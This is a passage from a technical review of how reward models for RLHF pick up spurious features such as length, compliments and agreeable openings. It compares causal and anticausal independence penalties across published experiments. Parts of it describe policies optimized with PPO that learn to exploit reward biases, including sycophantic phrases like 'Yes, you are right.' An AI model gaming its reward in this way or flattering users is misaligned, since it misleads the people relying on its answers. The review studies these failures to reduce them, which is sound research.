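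Repetition breaks the assumption that correctness and length are independent within a model. Suppose 10% of the smaller model's answers degenerate into repetition, which makes them all long and wrong, while the other 90% are correct 40% of the time and long 20% of the time, independently. Then 26% of the long rejected answers and 40% of the short ones are correct, so an invariant reward fails the label-conditional condition. Discarding truncated responses would restore the condition in this example, provided that all the repetitive answers reach the length limit. A model that sometimes writes out its reasoning creates a similar problem, except that its longer answers may be the more accurate ones.

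When the responses come from more models, the label identifies M less precisely. Suppose half of the chosen responses come from a model whose responses are correct 90% of the time and long 80% of the time, and half from one whose responses are correct 70% of the time and long 20% of the time. Then 86% of the long chosen responses are correct, compared with 74% of the short ones. The analyst again has to condition on the generating model, not just the label.

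Using more models may still improve training by making it harder to predict the label from style. Curci and colleagues built pairs from nine models ranked by benchmark score, then trained four other models on those pairs. Three of the four improved more, on average, than they had with single model pairs, but their results remained well below those from judged data.

It is less clear that style shortcuts caused the poor results with single pairs. One OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points from judged data but lost 0.1 on average with size-labelled pairs. Some of those pairs had almost no length difference, so length alone cannot explain the failure. Formatting was often distinctive too, but Curci and colleagues did not vary it to test its effect, and the judged data also came from different models.

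### Filtering and rewriting

Filtering pairs after fixing their labels can break independence conditional on the label. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues sampled 15 verdicts from an AI judge for each pair and discarded the pair if none agreed with the built-in label. The filter cannot reverse a label, but whether a pair is kept depends on both responses. If compliments sway the judge, being kept is a collider, so compliments can become correlated with the other features the judge weighs, even among pairs with the same label.

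In the earlier anticausal example, 90% of chosen answers are correct and 80% contain a compliment, compared with 10% and 20% of rejected answers. Suppose the judge again counts correctness and compliments equally, and the developer keeps a pair only if a single verdict agrees with the label. Among the chosen answers in the kept pairs, 91% of those with compliments and 96% of those without are correct. Allowing 15 attempts brings these figures closer together, to 90% and 92%, because almost all tied pairs then pass the filter. If the judge ignored compliments, the independence condition would still hold after filtering.

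A filter based only on length is safer. In its chat and multi-turn data, *Olmo 3* limits the length difference between chosen and rejected responses to 100 tokens. Without this filter, the chosen response was more than about 540 tokens longer in a fifth of the pairs from each source. If the rewards are jointly independent of both lengths, selecting pairs by length cannot make the rewards and lengths dependent. The same holds within each label, so the filter preserves both conditions, although larger length differences no longer appear in the data.

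Pairs made by rewriting one response to produce the other are harder to classify. In *RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model compares two responses, then edits the worse one as little as possible to improve it. The edited version becomes the chosen response in a new pair, and the original becomes the rejected one. One example corrects the Python expression for the last element of a list from L[0] to L[-1]. The rejected text existed before its label, but the teacher wrote the chosen text to be the preferred response.

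The rejected responses have all lost a comparison. If length swayed the teacher, even an invariant reward can be related to length among these responses. The rejected text also influences the chosen text, which the pairwise anticausal derivation assumes does not happen. Neither simple condition follows from this procedure without further assumptions.

Such pairs can still be useful for training. If an edit leaves length unchanged, a fixed bonus per token adds the same amount to both rewards and cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. Training on the pair therefore neither encourages a length bonus nor removes one the model already has. Testing for the bonus would require an edit that changes length while preserving quality. Zhou and colleagues also filter out pairs with small edits or small score differences, so the benefit depends on how similar the remaining pairs are.

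### Datasets that mix both directions

Tülu 3 is mostly a judged dataset, but 19,890 of the 271,409 pairs used to train its 8B model, or about 7%, are anticausal. For these pairs, GPT-4o relaxed one of the constraints in a prompt, and the response to the relaxed prompt was used as the rejected response to the original. The mix for the 70B model does not include them.

Size labels have since become a larger part of some open datasets. In the preference data for Olmo 3's reasoning models, which have 200,000 prompts, all chosen responses come from a 32B Qwen3 model and all rejected responses from a 0.6B one. The developers say too few open reasoning models existed to supply a varied pool for a judge. The data for Olmo 3's non-reasoning models combine size-labelled pairs, GPT-judged pairs, and multi-turn conversations whose last replies follow the size rule. In a development test, size labels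 alone gave an average score of 57.6, judged pairs alone 57.4, and the combination 60.4.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, describes training on the version of the reasoning dataset made for the 7B Olmo model. These examples show that both directions are in current use, but not how common each is across the field, because the Allen Institute for AI led both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, and Instella-MoE reuses the institute's data.

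In a dataset that mixes causal and anticausal pairs, an invariant reward can fail both the marginal and the label-conditional independence conditions. Suppose half of the pairs come from the causal example with compliments and half from the anticausal one. Among all answers, 62% of those with compliments are correct, compared with 38% of those without. Among chosen answers, the figures are 78% with compliments and 84% without. The marginal condition fails because of the anticausal pairs, and the label-conditional condition fails because of the causal pairs.

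The solution is to apply the marginal penalty to the judged pairs and the label-conditional penalty to the constructed pairs, with the further adjustments each procedure needs. This requires a record of how each pair was made, which the "chosen" and "rejected" labels do not provide.

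## Experiments on text classifiers with a known direction

The first evidence that a penalty should match the causal direction came from experiments on classifiers, published between 2021 and 2024. Each classifier labeled one text or image at a time, and the researchers either knew how the data arose or simulated it themselves. They could therefore apply both penalties to the same data and see which one made the classifier ignore the spurious attribute.

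### Two penalties on product reviews

Veitch and colleagues trained the language model BERT many times on each dataset, changing only the type of penalty and its weight λ. In their first experiment, the spurious attribute Z was artificial. They took 100,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, kept the first 20 tokens of each, and set the label to 1 for four or five stars. They set Z to 0 or 1 by a coin toss, then added the suffix "xxxxx" to the words "the" and "and" if Z was 1, or "yyyyy" if Z was 0. They then resampled the reviews so that Z equalled the label only 30% of the time. A classifier could therefore reach 70% accuracy by reading Z from the suffix and predicting the opposite value.

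These data are anticausal because reviewers wrote the text to explain their score. Because the suffix is artificial, swapping it for the other one creates the missing version of each review, and comparing predictions on the two versions measures invariance directly. With the label-conditional penalty, the swap changed the predicted label in as few as 1.4% of reviews, compared with 2.8% for the best result with the marginal penalty.

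Strong marginal penalties also made the predicted probabilities less sensitive to the swap, but accuracy became very low. The theory predicts this for anticausal data, where a strong marginal penalty favours a constant score.

Their next experiment used a natural attribute, sentiment, with the star rating as its proxy. From the same kind of reviews, they predicted two labels that sentiment should not affect. One was whether readers had voted the review helpful, the causal task described earlier. The other was whether the product had the category tag "Clothing", which boots, for example, usually lack. Predicting the tag is anticausal because the kind of product influenced what the reviewer wrote.

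In both datasets, 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones had the label 1. Veitch and colleagues reached these proportions by discarding reviews for the category tag, and by requiring different numbers of votes from positive and negative reviews for helpfulness. The different vote requirements make the star rating directly influence the label, whereas their theory describes a hidden confounder, but the marginal condition holds in both cases. They also dropped some reviews that had no votes, which is a mild form of selection, and their derivation of the marginal condition assumes there is no selection.

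The models were tested on text in which positive adjectives were replaced with negative ones and vice versa. The matching penalty reduced the resulting change in predicted probabilities in both datasets. On the category tag, however, the marginal penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the swapped adjectives.

The earlier anticausal example suggests why. Equalizing the average scores in that example meant subtracting 0.48 from the score of every answer with a compliment. Here, positive reviews have the tag less often, so equalizing them would mean adding a bonus for positive sentiment, and swapping the adjectives would then change the score.

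Veitch and colleagues also tested the classifiers on reviews where the association between sentiment and the label was weaker or reversed. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply, and the helpfulness classifier did worse than chance once sentiment agreed with the label 80% of the time, compared with 30% in training. The matching penalty gave the most stable accuracy in both datasets, but it somewhat lowered accuracy on reviews that resembled the training data.

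### Text written to fit a label

The MNLI dataset resembles constructed preference pairs more closely. Each example consists of two sentences and a label that classifies their relationship as contradiction, entailment or neutral. The annotators received the label first and wrote text to fit it. For contradictions, they often used a negation word such as "not", so a classifier can guess "contradiction" whenever it finds one.

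Veitch and colleagues used the presence of a negation word as Z and measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and Z that the classifier handles worst. The label-conditional penalty greatly raised worst-group accuracy and only slightly reduced overall accuracy. The marginal penalty brought no improvement over a model without a penalty. When λ was too large, the classifier gave every example the same label, and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

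This result is valuable because the researchers created neither the spurious association nor the causal direction. It also holds under two readings of the graph. Veitch and colleagues treat the negation word as a sign that the writer intended to use negation, and they link that intention to the label without an arrow. Kaur and colleagues treat negation as an effect of the label. In both graphs, holding the label fixed blocks the path between negation and the rest of the text. The same reasoning applies to a preference dataset in which the instruction to write a bad answer makes the answer short.

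### Balancing the data instead of penalizing the model

A developer can also try to remove a spurious association by changing the data. Schrouff and colleagues tested joint balancing, which makes the label and Z independent, on one causal and one anticausal task.

The anticausal task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. Coloured noise covered the top of each image, red for 95% of the low digits and 10% of the high ones. The causal task was to predict whether readers found an Amazon review helpful. Here Z was an artificial suffix on common words, and a simulated confounder influenced both the suffix and the label. Each model was tested on data like its own training data and on data with no association between Z and the label.

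| Training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy without the association | Worst-group accuracy without the association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, original | 0.937 | 0.717 | 0.380 |
| Digits, balanced | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.836 |
| Reviews, equal numbers of each label | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.092 |
| Reviews, jointly balanced | 0.574 | 0.583 | 0.399 |

Balancing the training data worked on the digits. A simple classifier could predict the colour of the noise from the original network's internal state 99.6% of the time, but it did no better than chance from that of the network trained on balanced data.

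The table alone doesn't show that balancing made the model lose useful content on the reviews. Schrouff and colleagues describe the fall from 0.658 to 0.574 as a large loss in performance, but the model that scored 0.658 could use the suffix, which helps only while the association lasts. Without the association, the jointly balanced model was slightly more accurate (0.583 against 0.558), although the difference is not much larger than the variation between training runs.

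The earlier causal example gives a reason to expect such a loss, because balancing made correctness depend on compliments. In general, the distribution of the Z-free part of the text after balancing is

P_balanced(X_Z^⊥ | Z) = Σ_l P(X_Z^⊥ | Z, L = l) P(L = l).

The right side is the same for every Z in anticausal data, but it usually varies with Z in causal-direction data, where the label is a collider. Schrouff and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation, where balancing removed the association between Z and the label (p = 0.34 in a chi-squared test) but created one between Z and the content that determines the label (p < 0.0001).

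If a developer then adds the marginal penalty, it penalizes the model for this new association. An invariant score now varies with Z, so reducing the penalty means discarding some of the content. In the review experiment, the marginal penalty alone kept accuracy nearly constant as the association between suffix and label changed. After balancing, medium penalties made accuracy less stable, and accuracy was lower overall for similar values of λ. Because all these models were tested on the same sets, this comparison is better evidence that combining balancing with the marginal penalty does harm than the fall from 0.658 to 0.574.

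The same problem arises if a developer discards human comparisons until the chosen answer has the spurious attribute no more often than the rejected one. In the earlier causal example with pairs, when only one answer contains a compliment, that answer wins 7/8 of the time, and the two answers are equally correct on average. If the developer balances the wins and losses, the average correctness of the answer with the compliment minus that of the other becomes 1/2 × 1/7 − 1/2 × 1 ≈ −0.43. An invariant reward would then appear biased against compliments.

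Balancing can fail in anticausal data too. In one version of the digit task, the noise was one colour if either the label or Z was 1 and the other colour if both were 0, which made the colour an entangled part of the image. A model trained on balanced data scored 0.903 on similar images but 0.672 on images where the colour was unrelated to the label, with a worst-group accuracy of zero. Adding the label-conditional penalty markedly improved worst-group accuracy.

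In another version, a green cross on one side of the image also predicted the label. The penalty on the noise colour then lowered worst-group accuracy to chance. Schrouff and colleagues suggest that the model relied exclusively on the cross. A reward model could similarly come to rely on formatting if length and formatting both predict the label and the developer penalizes only length.

### Why no single condition fits every dataset

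Kaur and colleagues prove that any method that always imposes the same independence condition fails on some datasets. They consider an attribute that doesn't influence the label, and distinguish four ways the attribute and the label can be related. The table shows which condition the relevant content satisfies in each case.

| Relationship between Z and the label | Content causes the label | Label causes the content |
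|---|---|---|
| None | Both conditions | Both conditions |
| The label causes Z | Label-conditional | Label-conditional |
| Confounding | Marginal | Label-conditional |
| Selection | Label-conditional | Label-conditional |

In their main graph, content causes the label. The label can also cause Z, for example if raters compare finished answers and the developer then adds headings to the chosen ones.

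The proof starts with a score that violates an independence condition the content satisfies. Such a score must depend on Z, so its average loss will differ between some datasets that differ only in the association between Z and the label. To keep the same loss on all such datasets, a model must therefore satisfy every condition that the content satisfies. But no condition appears in all four rows of the middle column, so any fixed choice of conditions will be wrong for some dataset. A constant score is an exception, but it predicts nothing.

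When the label causes the content, the label-conditional condition is valid in all four rows. So for constructed preference pairs that fit this graph, a developer can choose the condition without knowing how length and the label became related, though they do need to know this for judged pairs.

Kaur and colleagues also built a method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), that takes the type of relationship as an input and imposes the matching condition. They tested it on images against 15 other training methods:

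- On coloured digits, the colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. CACM reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 50.0% for the best alternative and 30.9% for standard training. Errors added to the labels limited the best possible result to 75%.
- On rotated digits, where the rotation was unrelated to the label, CACM had no advantage (62.4% against 62.5%).
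- On digits with both attributes, it reached 54.1%, compared with 49.3% for the best alternative.
- On photographs of toys that varied in lighting and camera angle, it reached 69.6%, compared with 64.2%. When the researchers deliberately exchanged the roles of the two attributes, its accuracy fell to 65.1%.

Part of the advantage may come from extra information, since CACM received the colour or lighting of each training image and the other methods did not. A fairer comparison gave all methods the same information and used photographs of birds whose background usually matched the type of bird. CACM's worst-group accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 78.5% for the next best method. In all of these image tests, the label either caused the attribute or was unrelated to it. Kaur and colleagues tested confounding and selection only on synthetic data with two numerical features. In these tests, as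 expected from the table, the label-conditional penalty did better under selection and the penalty without the label did better under confounding.

Grunenwald and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with the theorem. They applied the same method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), to three text datasets with three kinds of spurious association, and it beat standard training in all nine combinations. IRM uses several training sets and looks for features for which the same classifier is best in each. They made the spurious association stronger in one of the two training sets and reversed it in the test data. Compared with standard training, IRM was 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points more accurate on the test data and 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate on data like the training data.

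The two results are compatible. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the label proportions and the confounder's effect on the label the same in every training set, so IRM's assumptions held throughout. The theorem implies only that some other dataset would violate them. They also compared IRM with standard training, not with the penalty that matches each graph. A developer using this method on preference data would need several sources in which the association between length and the label differs.

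### When the direction depends on a user's beliefs

In all of these experiments, the direction depends on how the text and the label came about. Feder, Horowitz and colleagues (2022), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that when the label is a person's choice, the direction can depend on what that person believes. Consider someone deciding whether to buy a vintage-looking coat online without knowing its age. The shopper estimates the age from the description, the photograph and the reputation of the shop, then weighs the possibilities:

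perceived value = Σ_m v(description, photo, m) × P(m | description, photo, shop),

where m is the missing fact and v is what the coat would be worth to the shopper if m were true. The same coat can have a different perceived value in another shop, which creates an association between shop and choice.

Feder and colleagues give each user a personal causal graph. A causal user believes that an item's description and the platform's recommendation determine its value. An anticausal user believes that the value came first and gave rise to the description and recommendation. For example, this user may think a film has a high score because the system expects them to like it. The environment, such as the shop or the year, takes the place of Z. The theorem of Veitch and colleagues then implies that predictions should be independent of the environment for causal users, and independent of the environment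 given the choice for anticausal users.

The researchers tested causal users with about 2.9 million beer reviews, treating each year as an environment. A simulated user saw a beer with one of its reviews, and chose the beer if that reviewer's rating was above the beer's median. The researchers also varied the popularity of certain types of beer from year to year. Models trained on past years predicted choices in the next one. When tastes changed sharply, the model trained with the marginal penalty stayed accurate, while the other models' accuracy collapsed. In two years that resembled the training data, it was not the best model.

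The experiment for anticausal users used images of clothes. The simulated choice matched the item's gender category 75% of the time, and each image was then coloured red or green depending on the choice. When the association between colour and choice reversed between training and testing, only the model with a label-conditional penalty remained accurate.

They also distinguish users who think that recommendations follow from an item's attributes ("believers") from those who think that the platform presents attributes to justify a recommendation ("skeptics"). A believer and a skeptic can make the same choices in training yet need different invariant models. In a synthetic experiment with anticausal users, a model trained without a penalty was 78.0% accurate for skeptics in familiar environments and 50.0% in a new one. With the label-conditional penalty, accuracy in the new environment was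 75.6% when the training data came only from skeptics, 64.6% when it came from both groups, and 52.5% when it came only from believers.

These results provide little evidence about whether beliefs can reverse the causal direction in preference data. The researchers did not measure beliefs. In the clothing experiment, they applied the colour after the user's choice and based it on that choice, so the data would be anticausal whatever the user believed. A rater who compares two finished answers may believe that good writers produce long answers, but that belief affects only how the rater responds to length, so the data are still causal.

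The distinction between believers and skeptics is more relevant to raters. One rater may take citations as evidence of research, while another may see them as padding that makes a weak answer look credible. Both might choose the same answers in a dataset where cited answers are usually better, but disagree about answers with poor citations.

### From classifiers to reward models

None of these experiments trained a model on preferences between two responses to a prompt. In most of them, the classifier received one item, and the researchers controlled the association between Z and the label and often also made the label proportions equal. Even the natural datasets had nothing equivalent to a difficult prompt that makes answers both longer and less accurate. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how to apply their ideas to more complicated tasks such as question answering.

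The attributes were also easier to separate from the rest of the text than length is, so a penalty's success on them is weak evidence that it would work on length.

Model scale is another difference. Veitch and colleagues and Schrouff and colleagues used BERT in their text experiments, and Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model. A larger model may represent content and style more separately, which would make a penalty less harmful, or it may learn subtler ways to offset the effects of an attribute. These experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

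Reward models also have to meet a stricter standard than classifiers. A small bonus for compliments rarely changes a predicted label. If two answers are otherwise equally good, a bonus of 0.1 raises the predicted probability of preferring the complimentary one only from 0.50 to 0.525. But a developer who always selects the answer with the higher reward would pick the complimentary one every time. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the language model can learn to produce whatever earns the bonus, including texts unlike any in the training data. In these experiments, the researchers tested the classifier on fixed texts and images, so nothing was being optimized to exploit its remaining weaknesses.

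## Experiments on reward models

Wang and colleagues tested both penalties on reward models, using four datasets, each with a different spurious attribute. One of the two, the conditional penalty, treats chosen and rejected responses separately. In each experiment they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained a reward model, and then optimized the fine-tuned model against it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. Most of their results describe the final model's behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence of the reward model's biases.

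### A phrase added after the labels

The sycophancy experiment used 1,727 examples in which a user asks a question, suggests the correct answer and expresses doubt about it. Wang and colleagues put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen response with 80% probability, and otherwise at the start of the rejected one. After training, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts without a penalty, 62.64% with the marginal penalty and 19.78% with the conditional penalty.

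Causal theory offers an explanation for this order, though this is an inference that Wang and colleagues do not make. They added the phrase after they knew which response was chosen, so the label caused the attribute. In that case, Kaur and colleagues' analysis gives the label-conditional independence condition, whether the content causes the label or the label causes the content.

If every chosen answer is correct and every rejected answer is wrong, then 80% of the answers with the phrase are correct, compared with 20% of those without it. A reward that depends only on correctness therefore fails the marginal condition. It satisfies the label-conditional condition, because it is always high among chosen answers and always low among rejected ones.

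This argument shows which penalty is valid, but it doesn't fully predict how often the final model will use the phrase. If Q is correctness and Z is the presence of the phrase, the score Q − 0.6Z has the same average with and without the phrase. A marginal penalty that equalized averages could therefore make the reward model penalize the phrase, and PPO would remove it more thoroughly than it would with an invariant reward. The opposite happened in the experiment. Perhaps the marginal penalty was too weak to have this effect, since a stronger one would have reduced accuracy too much.

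The measure also makes it hard to tell how large the difference was. If each answer independently had the same chance of containing the phrase, the three results would correspond to rates of 99.8%, 99.1% and 96.8% per answer, which are almost the same. But if a fifth of the prompts always produced the phrase and the others never did, the conditional result would correspond to a rate of 20%. Reporting the average rate per answer would have shown the size of the difference.

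Wang and colleagues also do not report how often the model produced the phrase before PPO. They note that the fine-tuned model produced it by default, having learned from chosen responses that mostly contained it. An invariant reward gives PPO no reason to change that rate, so the right benchmark is the fine-tuned model's own rate, not zero. The phrase was also true whenever the user had suggested the correct answer, so the experiment measures how often the model uses a stock opening more than how often it endorses false claims.

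### Length and demographic attributes

In their experiments on length, Wang and colleagues used AlpacaFarm. Because this dataset compares finished responses, the theory favours the marginal penalty, with the prompt held fixed. They tried 60 combinations of settings, with 10, 20 or 30 length bins and values of λ from 0.1 to 100. For comparison, they trained 56 models without an independence penalty, most with an explicit deduction for length. Both penalties outperformed this baseline in comparisons with the fine-tuned model, but the results do not clearly favour either penalty.

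They also had the reward models rank 50 responses to each prompt. As λ increased, shorter responses moved up the ranking. They interpret this as a reduction in length bias, but a large enough λ could also produce a bias towards short responses. If quality and length are unrelated among the responses to a prompt, average length should be about the same at every rank under an invariant reward.

The discrimination experiment used 35,567 HH-RLHF conversations that mention demographic characteristics. In the evaluation, the final models made decisions about people, such as whether a patient should have priority for a kidney transplant. Some questions stated the person's race and gender, while others only implied them through a name. The scores below measure how strongly each characteristic affected the decisions, so lower is better.

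| Characteristic | No penalty | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, stated explicitly | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Gender, implied | 0.181 | 0.070 | 0.264 |
| Race, implied | 0.230 | 0.213 | 0.181 |
| Age, in the same questions | 0.261 | 0.036 | 0.060 |
| Overall average | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

The marginal penalty has the better overall average, as the theory predicts for human comparisons of finished replies. But the advantage comes entirely from gender, where the conditional penalty does worse than no penalty. In the questions with names, the average over race and age is about 0.12 under either penalty. The scores have no error estimates, so the gender result could reflect variation between training runs.

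The experiment may also be poorly suited to distinguishing between the conditions. Wang and colleagues describe sorting prompts into demographic groups. If the groups depend on the prompt alone, both responses in a pair belong to the same group, so each group contains equal numbers of chosen and rejected responses and the demographic attribute has no association with the label. An invariant reward then fails the label-conditional condition only if the attribute changes how raters choose between two responses. A bonus for a whole group of prompts also cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, so removing it need not change which response the model prefers.

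### Why the concept-bias data cannot separate the conditions

In the fourth experiment, Wang and colleagues turned reviews into preference pairs. Each prompt was a request for the sentiment of a review, the chosen response was the correct word, "positive" or "negative", and the rejected response was the other word. They filtered the training data so that every positive review was linked to a particular concept, such as food in restaurant reviews. They then measured the model's accuracy on reviews with and without the concept, and its tendency to answer "positive" or "negative" when the concept was present. The table shows their results for each dataset, averaged over three concepts, without regard to the direction of the bias.

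| Dataset and penalty | Accuracy without concept | Accuracy with concept | Size of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, none | 69.0 | 70.1 | 13.9 |
| Yelp, marginal | 97.2 | 97.7 | 3.8 |
| Yelp, conditional | 98.1 | 98.6 | 0.6 |
| IMDB, none | 74.4 | 73.9 | 18.2 |
| IMDB, marginal | 87.9 | 88.0 | 11.7 |
| IMDB, conditional | 60.6 | 57.6 | 6.2 |
| Amazon shoes, none | 59.5 | 67.0 | 9.9 |
| Amazon shoes, marginal | 58.3 | 65.3 | 2.3 |
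| Amazon shoes, conditional | 84.2 | 82.4 | 1.8 |

The conditional penalty resulted in less bias than the marginal penalty for eight of the nine concepts. But on IMDB it reduced accuracy to about 59%, well below that of the model without a penalty. A model that guesses at random has no concept bias, so part of the improvement on IMDB may reflect worse classification. On the Amazon reviews, the marginal penalty reduced the bias but slightly lowered accuracy, while the conditional penalty improved both.

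These results do not follow from the direction of the original reviews, in which a writer's opinion causes the text. The two responses in a pair share the same review, so holding "chosen" fixed does not hold sentiment fixed. The chosen group contains "positive" answers to positive reviews and "negative" answers to negative ones. Testing the theory's condition for anticausal data would require comparing reviews of the same sentiment with and without the concept. The filter made this impossible for positive reviews because it left none without the concept.

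An ideal reward would be 1 for the correct word and 0 for the incorrect one. Since every review has one of each, this reward has the same distribution with and without the concept, both overall and among chosen responses. It satisfies both conditions, so the experiment can't show which condition is right for the data.

The two penalties also differ in strength at the same λ. Suppose a reward model adds a bonus b to the answer "positive" whenever a review mentions food. Over all responses, this raises the average reward for food reviews by b/2. If a proportion p of food reviews are positive, it raises the average by pb among chosen responses and by (1 − p)b among rejected ones, which adds up to b. On the three datasets, Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 for the conditional penalty, and to 0.5, 3 and 1 for the marginal one.

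Only the sycophancy and discrimination experiments produced a winner that the theory can help to explain, and both winners match its prediction. If each result were a coin toss, both would match one time in four. The experiments also used different attributes, measures and amounts of data, any of which could have affected the outcome.

### Later methods that use the marginal condition

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, impose marginal independence on the features that a reward model receives, rather than on its scores. Their method, CARD, first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each text into a set of numbers and then reconstructs the text from them. The numbers form two groups, and only one group goes to the reward model. The autoencoder's loss is

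reconstruction loss + β × KL term + λ × HSIC(retained features, Z).

The KL term keeps the feature distribution close to a specified form, which may vary with Z only for the discarded group. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is a kernel measure of dependence.

Under certain assumptions, a model that matches the distribution of the data provably recovers all the features that are independent of Z, up to an invertible transformation. One assumption is that the text determines the hidden features. Another is that changing Z changes the distribution of the features that depend on it enough to reveal them. This guarantee is stronger than the one for an ordinary penalty, but it covers quality only if quality is independent of Z in the dataset.

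Ng and colleagues' own sycophancy data do not meet that requirement. The researchers add the agreeable phrase to the preferred response in 80% of prompts where the user suggests the correct answer, and to the rejected response in 20% of prompts where the user suggests a wrong one. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, 80% of responses with the phrase are correct, compared with 40% of those without it. Correctness would therefore not count as a feature the method should keep.

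CARD nevertheless outperformed the alternatives. Across test sets that varied in how often the phrase accompanied correct answers, its lowest accuracy was 0.63, compared with 0.54 for Wang and colleagues' method, 0.47 for an ordinary reward model and 0.49 for random scores. CARD's accuracy was always within 0.05 of that of a model trained without the added phrase, so most of its errors probably came from the small base model. The independence penalty is also only one term in the loss, so the trained features can still carry some information about correctness.

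In a concept-bias test, CARD's lowest accuracy was 0.60, compared with 0.34 for Wang and colleagues' method. Random scores reached 0.49 and had the lowest bias, so low bias alone is weak evidence of a good reward. Ng and colleagues report only one result per test for Wang and colleagues' method, so they do not compare its marginal and conditional versions.

There is also a proof for data where several raters have judged the responses but nobody has recorded the spurious attribute. If all raters value the same underlying qualities, and no spurious attribute influences every rater, the reward model should keep the features the raters share. This method would not remove a length bias that all raters share, because it would treat length as part of what they value.

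*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also states the marginal condition, but its training objective enforces something else. Its method, CausalRM, divides the language model's representation into a causal part and a non-causal part, and calculates the reward from the causal part alone. A second predictor, the adversary, tries to recover the preference label from the non-causal part. Training improves the adversary while changing the representation to make its task harder. Apart from two terms that limit the information in each part, the loss is

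preference loss + λ₁ × reconstruction loss − λ₂ × adversary's loss.

This objective removes information about the label from the non-causal part, which the reward does not use, but it does not directly remove information about length from the causal part, which the reward does use. If length helps to predict the label, adversarial training removes information about length from the non-causal part, and the reconstruction term then favours storing it in the causal part. The limit on information in the causal part may discourage this, but it is not specific to length.

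CausalRM still showed little sensitivity to length on mathematics problems. When chosen answers were grouped by length, the standard deviation of the groups' average rewards was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for an MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN, a method that gives length its own score and then discards it. Without the adversary, CausalRM's figure rose to 0.13. The adversary therefore helped in practice, although the reason is not clear from the objective. Because the test used only chosen answers, it partly checks independence conditional on the label, but not the marginal independence stated for the method.

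In a second test, on HH-RLHF, the researchers added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in the training data, then added it to both kinds equally often in the test data. CausalRM ranked 70.6% of test pairs correctly, compared with 67.1% for the MMD penalty and 59.2% for an ordinary reward model. On other dialogue datasets, the figures were 61.2%, 57.9% and 53.9% respectively.

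The original data are in the causal direction, but the label determined the prefix, so the label-conditional condition fits the theory better. Testing both MMD penalties would have been informative, because the dataset's direction alone suggests the marginal one, but the published comparison has only one MMD result per test.

CausalRM also improved results on data without an added prefix. Its accuracy was 85.6% on unfamiliar mathematics datasets, compared with 83.0% for an ordinary reward model, and 62.3% on unfamiliar dialogue datasets, compared with 59.7%. After PPO, models trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of familiar mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% for those trained with the ordinary model. The researchers also replaced correct final answers with wrong ones, leaving the rest of each solution unchanged. CausalRM lowered the reward in 86.1% of cases and the ordinary model in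 65.0%. These tests show that CausalRM responds better to correctness, which a length penalty could easily have harmed.

### Methods that change the pairs or the loss

Srivastava and colleagues create pairs that should tie. Their method, Crome, attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question, so that neither is relevant, and trains the reward model to score them equally. If Δ is the difference between the two rewards, the loss for a tied pair is

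−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

This term is lowest at Δ = 0, at 0.69, and rises to 1.13 when either answer scores 2 higher than the other. The paper's formula for the total loss has an extra minus sign before this term, which would favor large differences and is presumably a misprint.

For the unrelated questions, this requirement is stricter than independence. Each pair must tie, however different the answers' lengths, so a length bonus cannot cancel out across many pairs. But the requirement does not guarantee invariance on relevant questions, because a reward model could give every irrelevant answer the same low score and still add a length bonus to relevant ones.

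Crome also includes pairs in which a language model has improved or worsened one quality of an answer, such as its accuracy. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 base model, Crome raised the Bradley–Terry version's average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 79.1% to 85.5%, while Liu and colleagues' data augmentation method, RRM, reached 83.5%. In a version that compares two answers directly, Crome reached 87.8%, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM.

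A more relevant test changed the wording of prompts and answers without changing their meaning. The direct-comparison version of Crome beat the other models on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Srivastava and colleagues also rewrote each losing answer so that its content matched the winning one, and labelled the pair a tie. This variant did best on the reworded data, while the variant with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench. The rewritten pairs come closer to the missing counterfactual versions, provided the rewriting preserves quality.

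In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) used edited responses to change length and content separately. They sampled about 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was longer, and had GPT-4o-mini write versions with the same meaning but a different length. In 47% of the pairs, more than half of these edits reversed a reference reward model's preference.

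They treat those reversals as evidence that length determined the original choice, and use them to correct the labels. For example, if A beats B but a shortened A loses to B, the new training pair labels B as better than the shortened A. Another kind of pair labels A as better than a worse version of the same length, which gives the model no reason to learn a length bonus.

Length bias clearly fell, but there is less evidence that judgment improved. On pairs where people preferred a much shorter response, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, about the level of random guessing. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 48.6% to 50.6%. After PPO, however, the length-corrected win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, while the average response length fell by almost half.

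The edited pairs can introduce a new spurious attribute. In both examples above, GPT-4o-mini edited the rejected response but not the chosen one, so a reward model could learn to penalize signs of editing. Keeping only edits that reverse a preference also selects on both content and length. Kim and colleagues do not test either independence condition.

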